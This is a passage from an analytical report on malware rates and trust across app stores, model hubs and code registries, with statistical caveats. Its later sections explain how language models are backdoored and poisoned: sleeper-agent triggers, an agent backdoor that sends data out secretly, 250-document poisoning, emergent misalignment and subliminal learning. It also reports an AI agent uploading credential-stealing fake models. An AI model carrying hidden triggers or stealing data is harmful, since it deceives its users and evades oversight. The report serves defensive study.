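| Bazaar | 65.8 days | 95.4% |
| Samsung | 52.6 days | 91.3% |
| Huawei | 30.0 days | 91.5% |
| Xiaomi | 29.9 days | 92.2% |
| Oppo | 28.3 days | 92.3% |

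Shen and colleagues offer two explanations. Google Play has the most users, so attackers try hardest to get in and stay in. Google may also give developers more time to fix a problem, for example by removing an advertising component that collects too much data. Google Play does have more to deal with, having removed about 74,000 harmful files in the period, more than eight times as many as Samsung's store.

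The way the study measured time probably explains part of the gap as well. The researchers couldn't see inside the stores, so they counted the days between the first and last time a phone in their sample installed the app. The fewer phones that install an app, the more of its life this method misses. If n installations fall at random over a period of L days, the average time between the first and the last is

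L × (n − 1) / (n + 1)

An app that is really on sale for 90 days will therefore seem to last 60 days if five phones in the sample install it, but only 30 days if two do. Norton's customers were mostly in the United States and Europe, where people use Google Play, so apps from Chinese stores had fewer chances to appear in the sample. Among harmful apps that had moved from one store to another, the sample had an average of 4.6 phones per app on Google Play and between 1.3 and 2.7 on the other five stores. That difference alone could make harmful apps seem to last about twice as long on Google Play.

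It can't be the whole explanation, because among those same apps, those on Huawei's store lasted slightly longer than those on Google Play (63.5 days against 57.9), with far fewer phones per app. The safest reading is that harmful apps survive for weeks or months on all six stores, and that the study gives no reason to think Google Play removes them faster. The study is weaker evidence that Google Play removes them more slowly.

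The study also tracked apps across stores and found 3,533 harmful ones that appeared in a new store after disappearing from an old one. One was on Oppo's store for two weeks in August 2019, where it reached three phones in the sample, and then on Vivo's for five days, where it reached two. In September it appeared on Google Play, where it stayed until late January and reached 215. Like the makers of the Edge and Chrome shops, these companies apparently did not share what they knew, or did not act on it.

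Removing an app from a store doesn't remove it from people's phones. Android doesn't allow an outside security app to delete another app, so Norton's security app could only warn owners, who left harmful apps in place for about three weeks on average. They kept one family of fake apps for 29 days if it came from Google Play, compared with 15 days overall. Shen and colleagues think owners kept the Google Play copies longer because they trust the store. Owners also transferred harmful apps to new phones with backup tools, sometimes after the store had removed them.

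### Should app developers have to show identification?

Google's latest measure against harmful apps is to check the people who publish them. Android has always allowed *sideloading*, installing an app from outside the phone's official store. In August 2025 Google announced that developers would have to register with it even if they never use Google Play. According to Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rule, registration requires a fee, acceptance of Google's terms, government identification, evidence of the developer's signing key, and the identifiers of all the developer's apps.

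The rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, for apps from participating stores. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it will expand worldwide from January 2027. It starts with seven stores, including Google Play and Samsung's, and spreads over several months to every other way of installing an app. It applies to certified devices, meaning phones that come with Google's own apps and services.

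Google has softened its original plan. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without paying or showing identification. Experienced users can still install unregistered apps through an "advanced flow". *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) notes that Google has made this inconvenient on purpose. *Android's sideloading freedom is about to get a lot more complicated worldwide* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that it includes a 24-hour wait, which is a nuisance for enthusiasts but could ruin a telephone scam that depends on hurrying the victim. Because unregistered apps can still be installed, the campaign's claim that the update "irrevocably blocks" people from running software of their choice is too strong.

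Forsythe (2026), who manages app safety for Android, says in *Android developer verification* that the purpose of verifying developers' identities is to stop malicious ones from hiding behind anonymity. The Chrome Web Store's experience gives this some support, because banned extensions and their publishers kept coming back, and an identity check would make it harder to return under a new name. But criminals can buy identities, and the Fox Tempest group very likely used stolen ones to get certificates from Microsoft. An identity check would not have protected Cyberhaven's users either, because the attacker published under the name of a real company that Google already knew.

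Google says registered apps now account for over 99% of Android installs, which suggests most people will never notice the rule. The figure doesn't show how much harm the rule will prevent. That depends on how many harmful apps are among the rest and how many of their makers will register.

### F-Droid, which checks the code instead

F-Droid has offered free and open-source Android apps for more than 15 years and is one of the rule's strongest opponents. It doesn't ask developers who they are. Its volunteers inspect an app's public source code for advertising, trackers and anything that isn't open source, and F-Droid then compiles the app on its own server. Users get a file signed by the developer if the build is reproducible, and by F-Droid otherwise.

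This protects users from a developer who publishes clean source code and distributes something else, as the new owner of The Great Suspender did. F-Droid's *Inclusion Policy* also forbids apps from downloading other programs without the user's explicit consent, so an app isn't allowed to pass the review and then download malicious code unasked. Reviewers can still overlook something harmful in the source code. F-Droid also accepts some ready-made components from places such as Maven Central, PyPI and Node.js, so its users depend on those too.

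They also depend on F-Droid itself. When an app developer asked in the forum thread *How does F-Droid ensure that APK's are built from the given source?* how anyone could know that an app came from the stated source code, another user replied, "We trust the build server and the human that operates it." PrivSec.dev's *F-Droid Security Issues* objects that F-Droid's signature requires users to trust F-Droid as well as the developer. This objection is fair for the apps F-Droid signs, but not for the reproducible ones.

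In September 2025, F-Droid said that Google's registration rule would end the project. F-Droid can't force the volunteers who write its apps to register. It also refuses to register the apps itself, because whoever registers an app's identifier controls its distribution, and F-Droid would be taking that control from the apps' authors. It argues that Google Play has repeatedly hosted malware. It also argues that Google doesn't need the rule, because Play Protect, a scanner on every certified phone, already disables harmful apps from any source, and it concludes that Google's real aim is control.

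The argument about Play Protect is only partly convincing. A scanner has to recognise an app as harmful before it can disable it, whereas an identity check might discourage someone from publishing the app at all. The developers of LineageOS, a version of Android without Google's services, are more careful about Google's motives, which they don't claim to know. *LineageOS and Android's upcoming developer verification* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes them as saying that fraud is a real problem and that the restriction on developers is also convenient for Google.

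F-Droid is still operating. It announced version 2.0 of its app six days before the rule took effect in the first four countries (Mehta, 2026, *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown*). Google has published a guide for registering apps that are on open-source stores, and some of F-Droid's developers may use it. Once the rule reaches F-Droid in 2027, users with certified phones will have to go through the advanced flow to install unregistered apps.

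## Which kinds of source turn out to be malicious most often?

Google argues for registering app developers partly on the grounds that malware is far more common among apps from outside Google Play than among those on it. Estimates of the gap range from about 2 times to 100 times, largely because researchers counted different things. Published rates for AI models vary even more, and for code packages there are many counts but hardly any rates.

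### Android apps

The most detailed public measurement, *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias et al., 2020), used 2019 data from 12 million Android devices belonging to a security company's customers. Over four months, the company's software recorded 7.9 million different apps and, in most cases, the program that had installed them, such as an app store or a web browser. The study counted an app as unwanted if at least four of the antivirus programs on VirusTotal flagged it. This definition includes malware, but 60% of the unwanted files were milder nuisances, mostly related to advertising.

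According to NDTV, the research came from NortonLifeLock, which sells phone security software, and the IMDEA Software Institute in Madrid. NortonLifeLock benefits when phones seem dangerous, but it has no obvious reason to favour one app store over another.

Google Play supplied 67.5% of the unwanted installs (NDTV has 67.2%), more than all other sources put together. But it also supplied 87.2% of all installs. Alternative markets, meaning other companies' app stores, supplied 10.4% of the unwanted installs and 5.7% of all installs. If there were N installs and U of them were unwanted, the unwanted share for each source was

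Alternative markets: 0.104 U / 0.057 N = 1.82 × U/N  
Google Play: 0.675 U / 0.872 N = 0.77 × U/N

Dividing one by the other, an install from an alternative market was about 2.4 times as likely to be unwanted.

The same paper also puts the risk from alternative markets at five times that from Google Play, and from some of them at "up to 19 times". These figures count each distinct file once, however many people had installed it. Of the files from alternative markets, 3.2% were unwanted, against 0.6% from Google Play, a ratio of 5.3. The figure of 19 comes from comparing Google Play with Huawei's store, the worst of the ten largest, where 11.7% of files were unwanted. The rate was 0.7% for Amazon's store and 0.9% for Vivo's, so users can't infer much about a store's risk from the label "alternative market".

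The choice between installs and files also changes which source looks worst:

| How the app reached the phone | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Risk per install (Google Play = 1) | Risk per distinct file (Google Play = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Alternative markets | 5.7% | 10.4% | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| Restored from a backup or an old phone | 2.0% | 4.8% | 3.1 | 1.5 |
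| Mostly installed by hand from a file | 0.7% | 10.5% | about 19 | 4.0 |
| Added by software that came with the phone | 0.4% | 6.0% | about 19 | 2.0 |
| Web browser | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | unknown | 6.3 |

Software that came with the phone looks fairly safe when each file is counted once, but as bad as any source in the table when every install is counted. This software had installed only about 2,100 different apps, so a few unwanted ones that reached very many phones could produce that pattern. Kotzias and colleagues suspect that advertisers were paying phone makers and carriers for the installs. The browser row is probably incomplete, because the researchers couldn't tell where people had got the files they installed by hand, and some must have come from the web.

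The absolute rates are less reliable than the ratios between them. The researchers had VirusTotal reports for only 13% of the files and treated the rest as harmless. They estimated that 18% of devices encountered an unwanted app, but the estimate would have been 24% if they had counted every file flagged by at least two antivirus programs, and 10% if they had required fourteen.

### Google's figures and Lookout's

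The gap between app sources depends heavily on whether you count devices or installs, as figures Google used to publish show. Google's *Android Security & Privacy 2018 Year In Review* (2019) reported that 0.08% of devices that used only Google Play had a harmful app, compared with 0.68% of devices that had also installed apps from elsewhere, a rate about 8 times as high. Counted by installs, the rates were 0.04% for Google Play and 0.92% for other sources, which is 23 times as high.

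The ratio depends just as much on how harm is defined. That year Google began to count click fraud, in which an app secretly clicks on advertisements. Without it, the rate would have been 0.017% instead of 0.04% on Google Play and 0.80% instead of 0.92% outside it, which would have raised the ratio from 23 to about 47. Google's data for that year therefore support a ratio of 8, 23 or 47.

The newer claims lack this detail. Frey (2025), in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, wrote that Google had found "over 50 times more malware" from apps sideloaded from the internet than on Google Play. Seven months later, Forsythe gave a figure of over 90 times for "sideloaded sources". Neither gives a total or explains whether Google counted apps, installs or phones. The gap may have widened that fast, or Google may have changed its method. Google makes money from Google Play, and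 Frey and Forsythe each used their figure to justify the registration rule they were announcing.

Outsiders can't repeat the 2018 comparison to check, because the device chart in Google's *Android ecosystem security* covers only harmful apps that came from Google Play. In its review of 2025, Google counts 27 million new malicious apps from outside the store and 1.75 million rule-breaking apps that it blocked from being published there. Nobody can calculate a rate from either count, and an app can break the store's rules without being malware.

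Lookout's *Android and The Sideloading Security Gap* (2026) reports the highest ratio, with malware 100 times as common in the apps the company analysed from outside Google Play (3%) as in those from Google Play (0.03%). Lookout sells protection against sideloaded apps, and it doesn't give the number of apps or explain how it chose them. A security firm that mostly analyses files somebody already finds suspicious will get a high rate.

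Lookout's 3% is close to the 3.2% that Kotzias and colleagues found for alternative markets. Almost all of the difference is in the rates for Google Play, where Lookout's is 0.03% and theirs is 0.6%. One likely reason is that many of the unwanted files on Google Play in 2019 were adware, which Lookout may not count as malware. Google may also have become better at keeping malware out.

All these sources agree that Google Play is safer per app than the average alternative, and their interests differ enough that this is probably true. I would not put much weight on any particular estimate of how many times safer it is.

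The averages also combine very different sources. "Sideloaded" covers both an app from F-Droid and a file from a link in a scam message, and none of the figures separates them.

A store can be safer than other sources and still be where most people encounter bad apps. Android Authority's *If Google is serious about Android scams, there's a bigger problem* (2026) criticizes Google for restricting sideloading while millions of users encounter malware on Google Play itself. The 2019 data support both sides, since Google Play had a low rate of unwanted installs but accounted for two thirds of the total. The rate matters for choosing where to get an app, but anyone deciding where to spend money on prevention needs the total.

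### AI models: 41 in 105,000

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) compares three model hubs using the same tool. Many model files use pickle, a Python format for saving objects, and opening a pickle file can run any commands its author put there. Most scanners check the file against a list of dangerous function names, so an attacker can often get past them by using a function that isn't on the list.

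Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, opens and runs each model on an isolated machine. It records the running program's requests to the operating system, identifies which ones the model caused, and compares the sequence with 195 attack patterns. Under most of these patterns, a model that reads a password file raises an alarm only if it also does something harmful with the file, such as sending roughly as much data as it read to an outside address.

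The researchers scanned models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious models among 105,000 on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600. They found none among 30,000 on ModelScope, a hub run by Alibaba, or among 10,000 on Kaggle, a data-science site owned by Google.

One of the 41 was labeled as a version of Alibaba's Qwen2 model. Its weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but the file was 10 kilobytes. Opening it gave a remote attacker a command line on the user's machine. It had 108 downloads in the three days before ModelShield flagged it, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it.

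Among existing scanners, ModelScan caught 12 of the 41 models (29%), PickleScan 23 (56%), Fickling 33 (80%) and ModelAudit 38 (93%). Hugging Face uses PickleScan, among other scanners, and had fully flagged only six of the models when Ali and Case scanned them.

ModelShield scores 100% on this list because the list consists of what it found. For a fairer test, Ali and Case ran the four other scanners on 10,000 of the models and checked every warning by hand. Of the 565 models that drew a warning, 8 were malicious and the rest were false alarms. ModelShield had caught 5 of the 8. If it misses three in eight generally, the 105,000 models contained about 66 malicious ones, though eight cases are too few to be sure of that. ModelShield also misses attacks that work only on Windows, because it runs only on Linux, and attacks that wait for a particular input or date.

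### Who uploaded the 41?

Most of the 41 don't look like attempts to harm anyone. At least 33 have "bypass", "poc" (proof of concept) or "rce" (remote code execution) in their names, as in "picklescan-bypass-poc". An attacker would be unlikely to choose such a name, so the uploaders were probably security researchers showing that they could get past a scanner. Thirty-five of the 41 had no downloads when ModelShield found them, and the other six had 424 in total.

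Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware: the fake Qwen2 model and one that collected information about the user's machine and sent it to outside servers. Even these have "test" in the name of the model or the account. Counting only these two, the rate of malware is about one in 52,500, a twentieth of the headline rate.

The researchers kept scanning Hugging Face until 19 August and found another 105 malicious models among 224,164. That is one in 2,100, much the same rate as before. They again classed two as real-world malware, which brings the total over both periods to four in about 329,000 models, or one in 82,000.

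### What can zero cases prove?

If Kaggle had the same rate as Hugging Face, the chance of finding no malicious models among 10,000 would be

(1 − 41/105,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02

or about 2%. For ModelScope, with 30,000 models, it would be about one in 120,000. On these figures luck is an unlikely explanation for Kaggle's zero and a hopeless one for ModelScope's.

But the formula assumes that malicious models turn up independently, and these didn't. The 41 came from about 20 accounts, one of which uploaded nine. If we assume instead that the accounts turn up independently, the rate is about 20 per 105,000 models, and the chance of finding no malicious models rises to 15% for Kaggle and 0.3% for ModelScope. Kaggle's result could then easily be luck, but ModelScope's still needs another explanation.

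The simplest explanation is that people upload files to Hugging Face to show they can evade its scanners. Ali and Case call Hugging Face the hub that attackers and security researchers target most. The other hubs may also reject or delete bad files sooner, or hold more models in formats that can't run code. Attackers on those hubs may also favour methods that ModelShield can't detect.

The study found no real malware on Kaggle or ModelScope, but this gives users no good reason to think that either is safer from real attacks. At a rate of two cases per 105,000 models, a sample of 10,000 would contain none 83% of the time, and a sample of 30,000 would contain none 56% of the time.

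If a sample of n items contains no cases, the true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. (3/n is approximately the rate p at which the chance of no cases, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5%.) Kaggle's rate could therefore be as high as one in 3,300, which is not far below Hugging Face's, and ModelScope's could be as high as one in 10,000. To show that a hub's rate is below one in 100,000, a study would have to check 300,000 models and find no malicious ones. Even that might not be enough if uploads are clustered, because the rule assumes each model is independent of the others.

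### Why other counts of bad models differ

Ali and Case found 41 malicious models among the 105,000 they examined. They cite an earlier scan with the tool MalHug, which found 91 among more than 705,000 models on Hugging Face, or one in 7,700. At that rate, they would have found about 14. The difference is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that Hugging Face has become three times as dangerous. MalHug looked for suspicious code without running the models, so it may have missed a larger share of the malicious ones. People may also have started uploading more demonstrations, and a handful of accounts can upload dozens.

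*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes another tool that runs models and watches what they do. The tool found 23 malicious files among 77,974 from Hugging Face repositories last updated in 2025. The researchers tested only formats that two popular programming frameworks use, and turned off the frameworks' safety features. They watched each file only as it opened, so they could have missed models that act only later, as 19 of the 41 models in Ali and Case's list did.

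At the other extreme, *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) starts from 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security company's database had flagged by January 2026. Hugging Face hosted about 2.1 million models that month, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026), which would make the flagged share 0.8%. One flagged model, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads. The database flags models for unsafe contents, but Ali and Case's 557 false alarms suggest that many such warnings are about harmless files.

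| Count on Hugging Face | Found | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models flagged as unsafe (Nguyen and colleagues) | 16,977 | about 2.1 million | 1 in 120 |
| Malicious when run (Ali and Case, spring 2026) | 41 | 105,000 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Malicious when opened (*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis*) | 23 | 77,974 files | 1 in 3,400 |
| Suspicious code (MalHug) | 91 | over 705,000 | 1 in 7,700 |
| Real-world malware (Ali and Case, both periods) | 4 | about 329,000 | 1 in 82,000 |
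| Malicious repositories in Düzgün's scan | 5 | 3.27 million | 1 in 650,000 |

The highest rate in the table is more than 5,000 times the lowest. Düzgün's count is probably so low because it covered malware hidden in GGUF files, a format the other scans mostly left out.

Researchers disagree about what counts as malicious even when they examine the same files. Several groups test their tools on a collection of 84 models that its compilers labelled malicious. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis* relabelled 21 of them as harmless, including 18 that do little more than print a message. Its tool missed none of the malicious models under the new labels, compared with 26% under the old ones. The relabelling is defensible, since printing a message hurts nobody, but a user might still prefer to avoid a model whose author hid a command in it.

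### Code packages

The most useful distinction among malicious packages is between fakes, which were malicious from the start, and hijacked packages, which were trusted until an attacker took them over. In the Databricks study of roughly 5,400 malicious npm packages, the hijacked 7% had over 99% of the download exposure, so the average hijacked package had at least 1,300 times the exposure of the average fake. Fakes are the main concern for somebody who picks an npm package at random, but people who install only well-known packages have more reason to worry about hijacking.

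It is harder to say how common either is. The 5,400 npm packages equal less than 0.2% of the more than three million on the registry, but they accumulated over eleven months and npm has removed many of them, so a better comparison would be with all the packages published in the same period. PyPI's figure of more than 2,000 in 2025 counts malware reports, and several people can report the same package and some reports are mistaken, so nobody can tell from these two numbers which registry is riskier. For crates.io there are well-documented cases, such as rustdecimal and finch-rust, but no comparable total.

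Filippo Valsorda, a professional open-source maintainer, looked at how trusted projects are compromised. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* lists all 18 cases Valsorda could find and excludes packages that were malicious from the start.

| How the attacker first got in | Cases |
|---|---|
| Phishing, usually a fake email about the maintainer's account | 5 |
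| Unsafe build triggers on GitHub | 5 |
| Stolen or exposed credentials | 5, of which 3 are guesses |
| Handover of the project to the attacker | 2 |
| Expired domains and abandoned usernames | 1 |

Phishing worked even against a maintainer who used one-time login codes, because a fake login page can collect the code too. The unsafe triggers are settings that run a project's scripts, with the project's permissions, whenever a stranger proposes a change or posts a comment. An attacker can hide commands in the proposal. One of the handovers was at XZ Utils. In the other, the attacker bought the web domain and GitHub account of polyfill.io, a service that supplied code to websites. One of the uncertain credential cases may also have been a handover.

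Valsorda's list shows how projects are compromised but not how often, because it doesn't give the total number of projects that could have been. It also counts each incident once, whether the attacker reached one package or hundreds. The causes can be hard to establish. Valsorda first attributed the compromise of reviewdog and changed-files to a handover, then changed the cause to an unsafe trigger in April 2026.

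Most of these weaknesses have little to do with a publisher's size. A company can misconfigure its build, or an employee can fall for a fake email, as one did at Cyberhaven. A lone volunteer seems more likely to sell or give away the whole project to a stranger, but two or three cases can't establish that.

### Sources that look harder find more

These rates include only the malware that somebody noticed. Suppose two hubs each have one malicious model per thousand, and reviewers catch 80% of them at one hub and 20% at the other. The published rates will be 0.08% and 0.02%, so the hub with better reviewers will look four times as dangerous. Ali and Case avoided much of this problem by using the same tool on all three hubs. The problem is serious when each figure comes from a different company with its own scanner, and it could make a popular, closely watched source look worse than an obscure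 one.

A rate also has to fit the decision. Suppose a person installs 50 apps from Google Play and one from elsewhere, at the 2018 rates of 0.04% and 0.92% per install. The chance that at least one of the 50 is harmful is

1 − (1 − 0.0004)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.02

or about 2%, which is twice the risk from the single sideloaded app. Google Play is 23 times safer per install here, yet it contributes more of this person's risk. (The example treats installs as independent. Google found harmful apps on only 0.08% of devices that used nothing but Google Play, probably because harmful installs cluster on certain phones and Google removes many of the apps before a scan can count them.)

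### What nobody seems to have measured

The most obvious missing comparison is between individual and institutional publishers on the same hub. Most accounts in Ali and Case's list look personal, but the researchers don't report how many of the 105,000 models came from individuals. If individuals uploaded 95% of them, we would expect about 39 of the 41 malicious models to come from individuals even if they were exactly as trustworthy as institutions.

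No one seems to have compared long-established individuals with app stores either. The figures for sideloading combine developers' own websites with scam sites, so they don't show whether it is risky to download a program from someone whose work the user has followed for years. None of the scans above gives a rate for models with backdoors in their weights, and most look only for attacks on the computer. The database that Nguyen and colleagues used does cover backdoors that change a model's answers, but only those built into the model's structure, and the total of 16,977 also includes models that could attack the computer.

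To compare publishers at the rate of real malware that Ali and Case found, a researcher would have to scan about 410,000 models each from individuals and institutions to expect five cases in each group. Hugging Face has more than enough models for that. It also knows which accounts belong to organisations, which files it has disabled and how many people downloaded them, so it could probably publish the comparison without scanning anything new.

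## Why can model weights not be inspected like code?

Most of the scans that found malicious models on Hugging Face looked for attacks on the user's computer. A model can also do harm through what it learned in training. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats these as separate problems. In the first, somebody hides ordinary malware in a model file, and malware scanners are the right defence. In the second, somebody trains the model to misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase, and the file contains nothing but numbers. A safe file format helps only with the first problem.

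### Code that runs when a model loads

A pickle file is a small program rather than a list of values. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how Python rebuilds the saved object by carrying out the file's instructions one at a time. Some instructions fetch a Python function by name, and others call it. A legitimate model file might use them to call the function that reads its weights from disk, but an attacker can use them to call os.system, which passes a command to the operating system. The attack can therefore finish before the user types a question.

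Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 as a replacement. It stores only the weights and a description of how they are arranged. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so the loader only copies numbers into memory. The loader also rejects a file whose declared contents don't fill it exactly, as Düzgün notes, so Mir2k could not have attached a Windows program to the end of a safetensors file.

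Pickle is still common. Kellas and colleagues found that in March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle file, and 21% offered the model in no other format. The pickle-only group included 29 of the 100 most-downloaded models, and more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel. It accounted for over 400 million downloads a month. Repositories with both formats had another 1.7 billion, and for those the user's software determines which file is opened. The share may have fallen since, but downloads of pickle models were still rising at the time.

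Users who need a pickle file can load it with restrictions on which functions it can call. Since version 2.6, PyTorch, the main library for building models, has by default allowed only those on a short approved list. But 15.4% of the popular pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues sampled had a model that won't load this way, and some libraries switch the restriction off to get around this. Kellas and colleagues built a tool that reads a library's source code to work out which functions its genuine models need, and allows only those. In their test, it blocked all 84 malicious models, but also about a fifth of the 252 harmless ones.

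A repository can also contain dangerous files next to the weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that on 24 November an AI agent uploaded fake models that stole credentials. A configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python scripts, which ran before the loader reached any weights if the user had turned on the trust_remote_code option. One of the fakes had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day. A user who loads only safetensors files and leaves that option off avoids most of this kind of attack.

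### A backdoor made of numbers

In source code, a backdoor is a condition and an action that somebody wrote down, such as "if the password is this, let the user in". A reviewer who finds the right line can see both. In a model, the same rule may be spread over a huge number of weights that also affect other behavior. But Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor in an AI agent by editing just a few neurons, according to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*. Even then, somebody looking at the numbers would see nothing suspicious about those neurons.

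Running a model, instead of inspecting its weights, reveals a backdoor only if the test happens to include the trigger. Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, breaks text into pieces called *tokens*, from a vocabulary of 262,144. There are 262,144³ possible triggers of three tokens, or about 18 million billion. A tester who tried a thousand every second would need around 570,000 years to try them all.

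In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which made this problem widely known, researchers built backdoors into models, which behaved well until a cue appeared, such as a particular year in the prompt, and then wrote harmful text. The backdoors survived the usual kinds of safety training. Later work has extended the idea to agents that can use tools. In *SilentCall* (2026), a system date in 2026 makes the agent send data to an outsider, while the answer it shows the user stays the same. The trigger can also be an action, as in a backdoor cited by *You Are the Trigger* (2026) that activates when the user fine-tunes the model.

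### Can a backdoor be impossible to detect?

Some models can contain backdoors that no practical inspection of their weights would reveal, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change a few insignificant details in any application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it.

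One construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. The doctored classifier checks whether certain digits in the application are a valid signature on the rest, and changes its answer if they are. Suppose a tester can submit applications and read the answers but can't look inside. The tester would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the doctored classifier differs from the honest one. The theorem assumes only that nobody can forge signatures. The construction protects the attacker less when the weights are open, because a user can look inside and may notice the part that checks signatures.

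Another theorem covers testers who have full access, including to the weights and the training data. The company follows the normal training procedure but replaces its random numbers with numbers that only look random. Telling the two kinds of numbers apart would mean solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these lattice problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no efficient test for the backdoor can do meaningfully better than guessing.

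The proof applies to one older training method, random Fourier features. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result, under a different assumption, for networks with a single hidden layer. Neither resembles a modern language model. The theorems rule out a general test that catches every possible backdoor in every kind of model, but they don't show that the backdoors people plant in language models are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted through poisoned training data probably leave traces.

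"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" considers ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. Further training may not remove one, because the paper's signature-based backdoors can be made to survive it. Adding random noise to each input works if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are, but an attacker who knows about the noise can make larger changes. A supplier might instead prove that it trained the model as agreed, which requires evidence about the model's history and not just its weights.

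### 250 poisoned documents

A laboratory can train a backdoor into its own model without knowing it, because much of its training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Planting harmful examples in training data is called *data poisoning*. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models hard to poison.

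*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the bigger ones were trained on proportionally more text. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

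The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues measured success using perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable text is, because gibberish is hard to predict. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. A 0.1% share would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

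Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, to answer harmful requests that included a trigger. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Answering such requests is more worrying than producing gibberish, which would mostly be a nuisance.

The main result may not carry over fully to real attacks. The researchers put their documents straight into the training data, whereas an attacker would have to get them past a laboratory's filters. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. The largest models in use also have far more than 13 billion weights. But the main result removes one reason to think bigger models are safer, and it means that even a user who rightly trusts a laboratory's intentions depends on how well it screens its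 data.

### What fine-tuning can change

*Follow the Gradient* (2026), a paper about tracing damage to a model's safeguards back to the training data, cites earlier work reporting that fine-tuning can accidentally make a safety-trained model less safe. A hobbyist who trains a model to write better fiction may therefore unknowingly publish one that also refuses fewer dangerous requests.

In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) mixed correct and incorrect examples in training sets of 6,000. The share of incorrect examples needed to cause the broader misbehaviour was between 25% and 75%, so a few mistakes in a dataset probably wouldn't be enough.

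Many fine-tuners train on text that another model wrote, and a model can pass on its traits through text that doesn't mention them, which researchers call *subliminal learning*. This seems to require that the two models share a base model, as many community fine-tunes do. Filtering the text may not help. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a misaligned teacher model guided the training of a student on the student's own answers. The researchers removed the 15% to 20% of answers that an AI judge considered misaligned or incoherent. The student built on Llama then gave misaligned answers 39.6% of the time, compared with 39.3% without the filter. Students built on two other models showed equally little benefit.

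Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. They told Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to respond only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model trained on those lists still answered everything in English. The researchers then mixed in 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users. The model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones produced German at most 4% of the time.

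Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Suppose the German trait can come from the task (continuing a list of numbers) or from the name Michael, and the task is three times as prominent in the prompt. Give them weights a and b. When the model sees only poisoned lists, the task and the name always appear together, so training requires only that

3a + b = 1

Training tends to prefer small weights, and the solution with the smallest a² + b² is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The name accounts for only a tenth of the effect, so mentioning Michael in a different task does little. The clean lists contain the task without the name and show no trait, which adds the requirement 3a = 0. Now a = 0 and b = 1, and the name does all the work. (The factor of three is only for illustration.)

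This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that clean data made little difference, because their fine-tuning experiment matched each poisoned request with a clean one that the model refused, so the contrast was always there. But a fine-tuner who checks each dataset separately could miss a backdoor, since two datasets that look harmless when tested alone could create one together. Clarke and colleagues used small models and datasets built for the purpose, so nobody knows how often this happens by chance.

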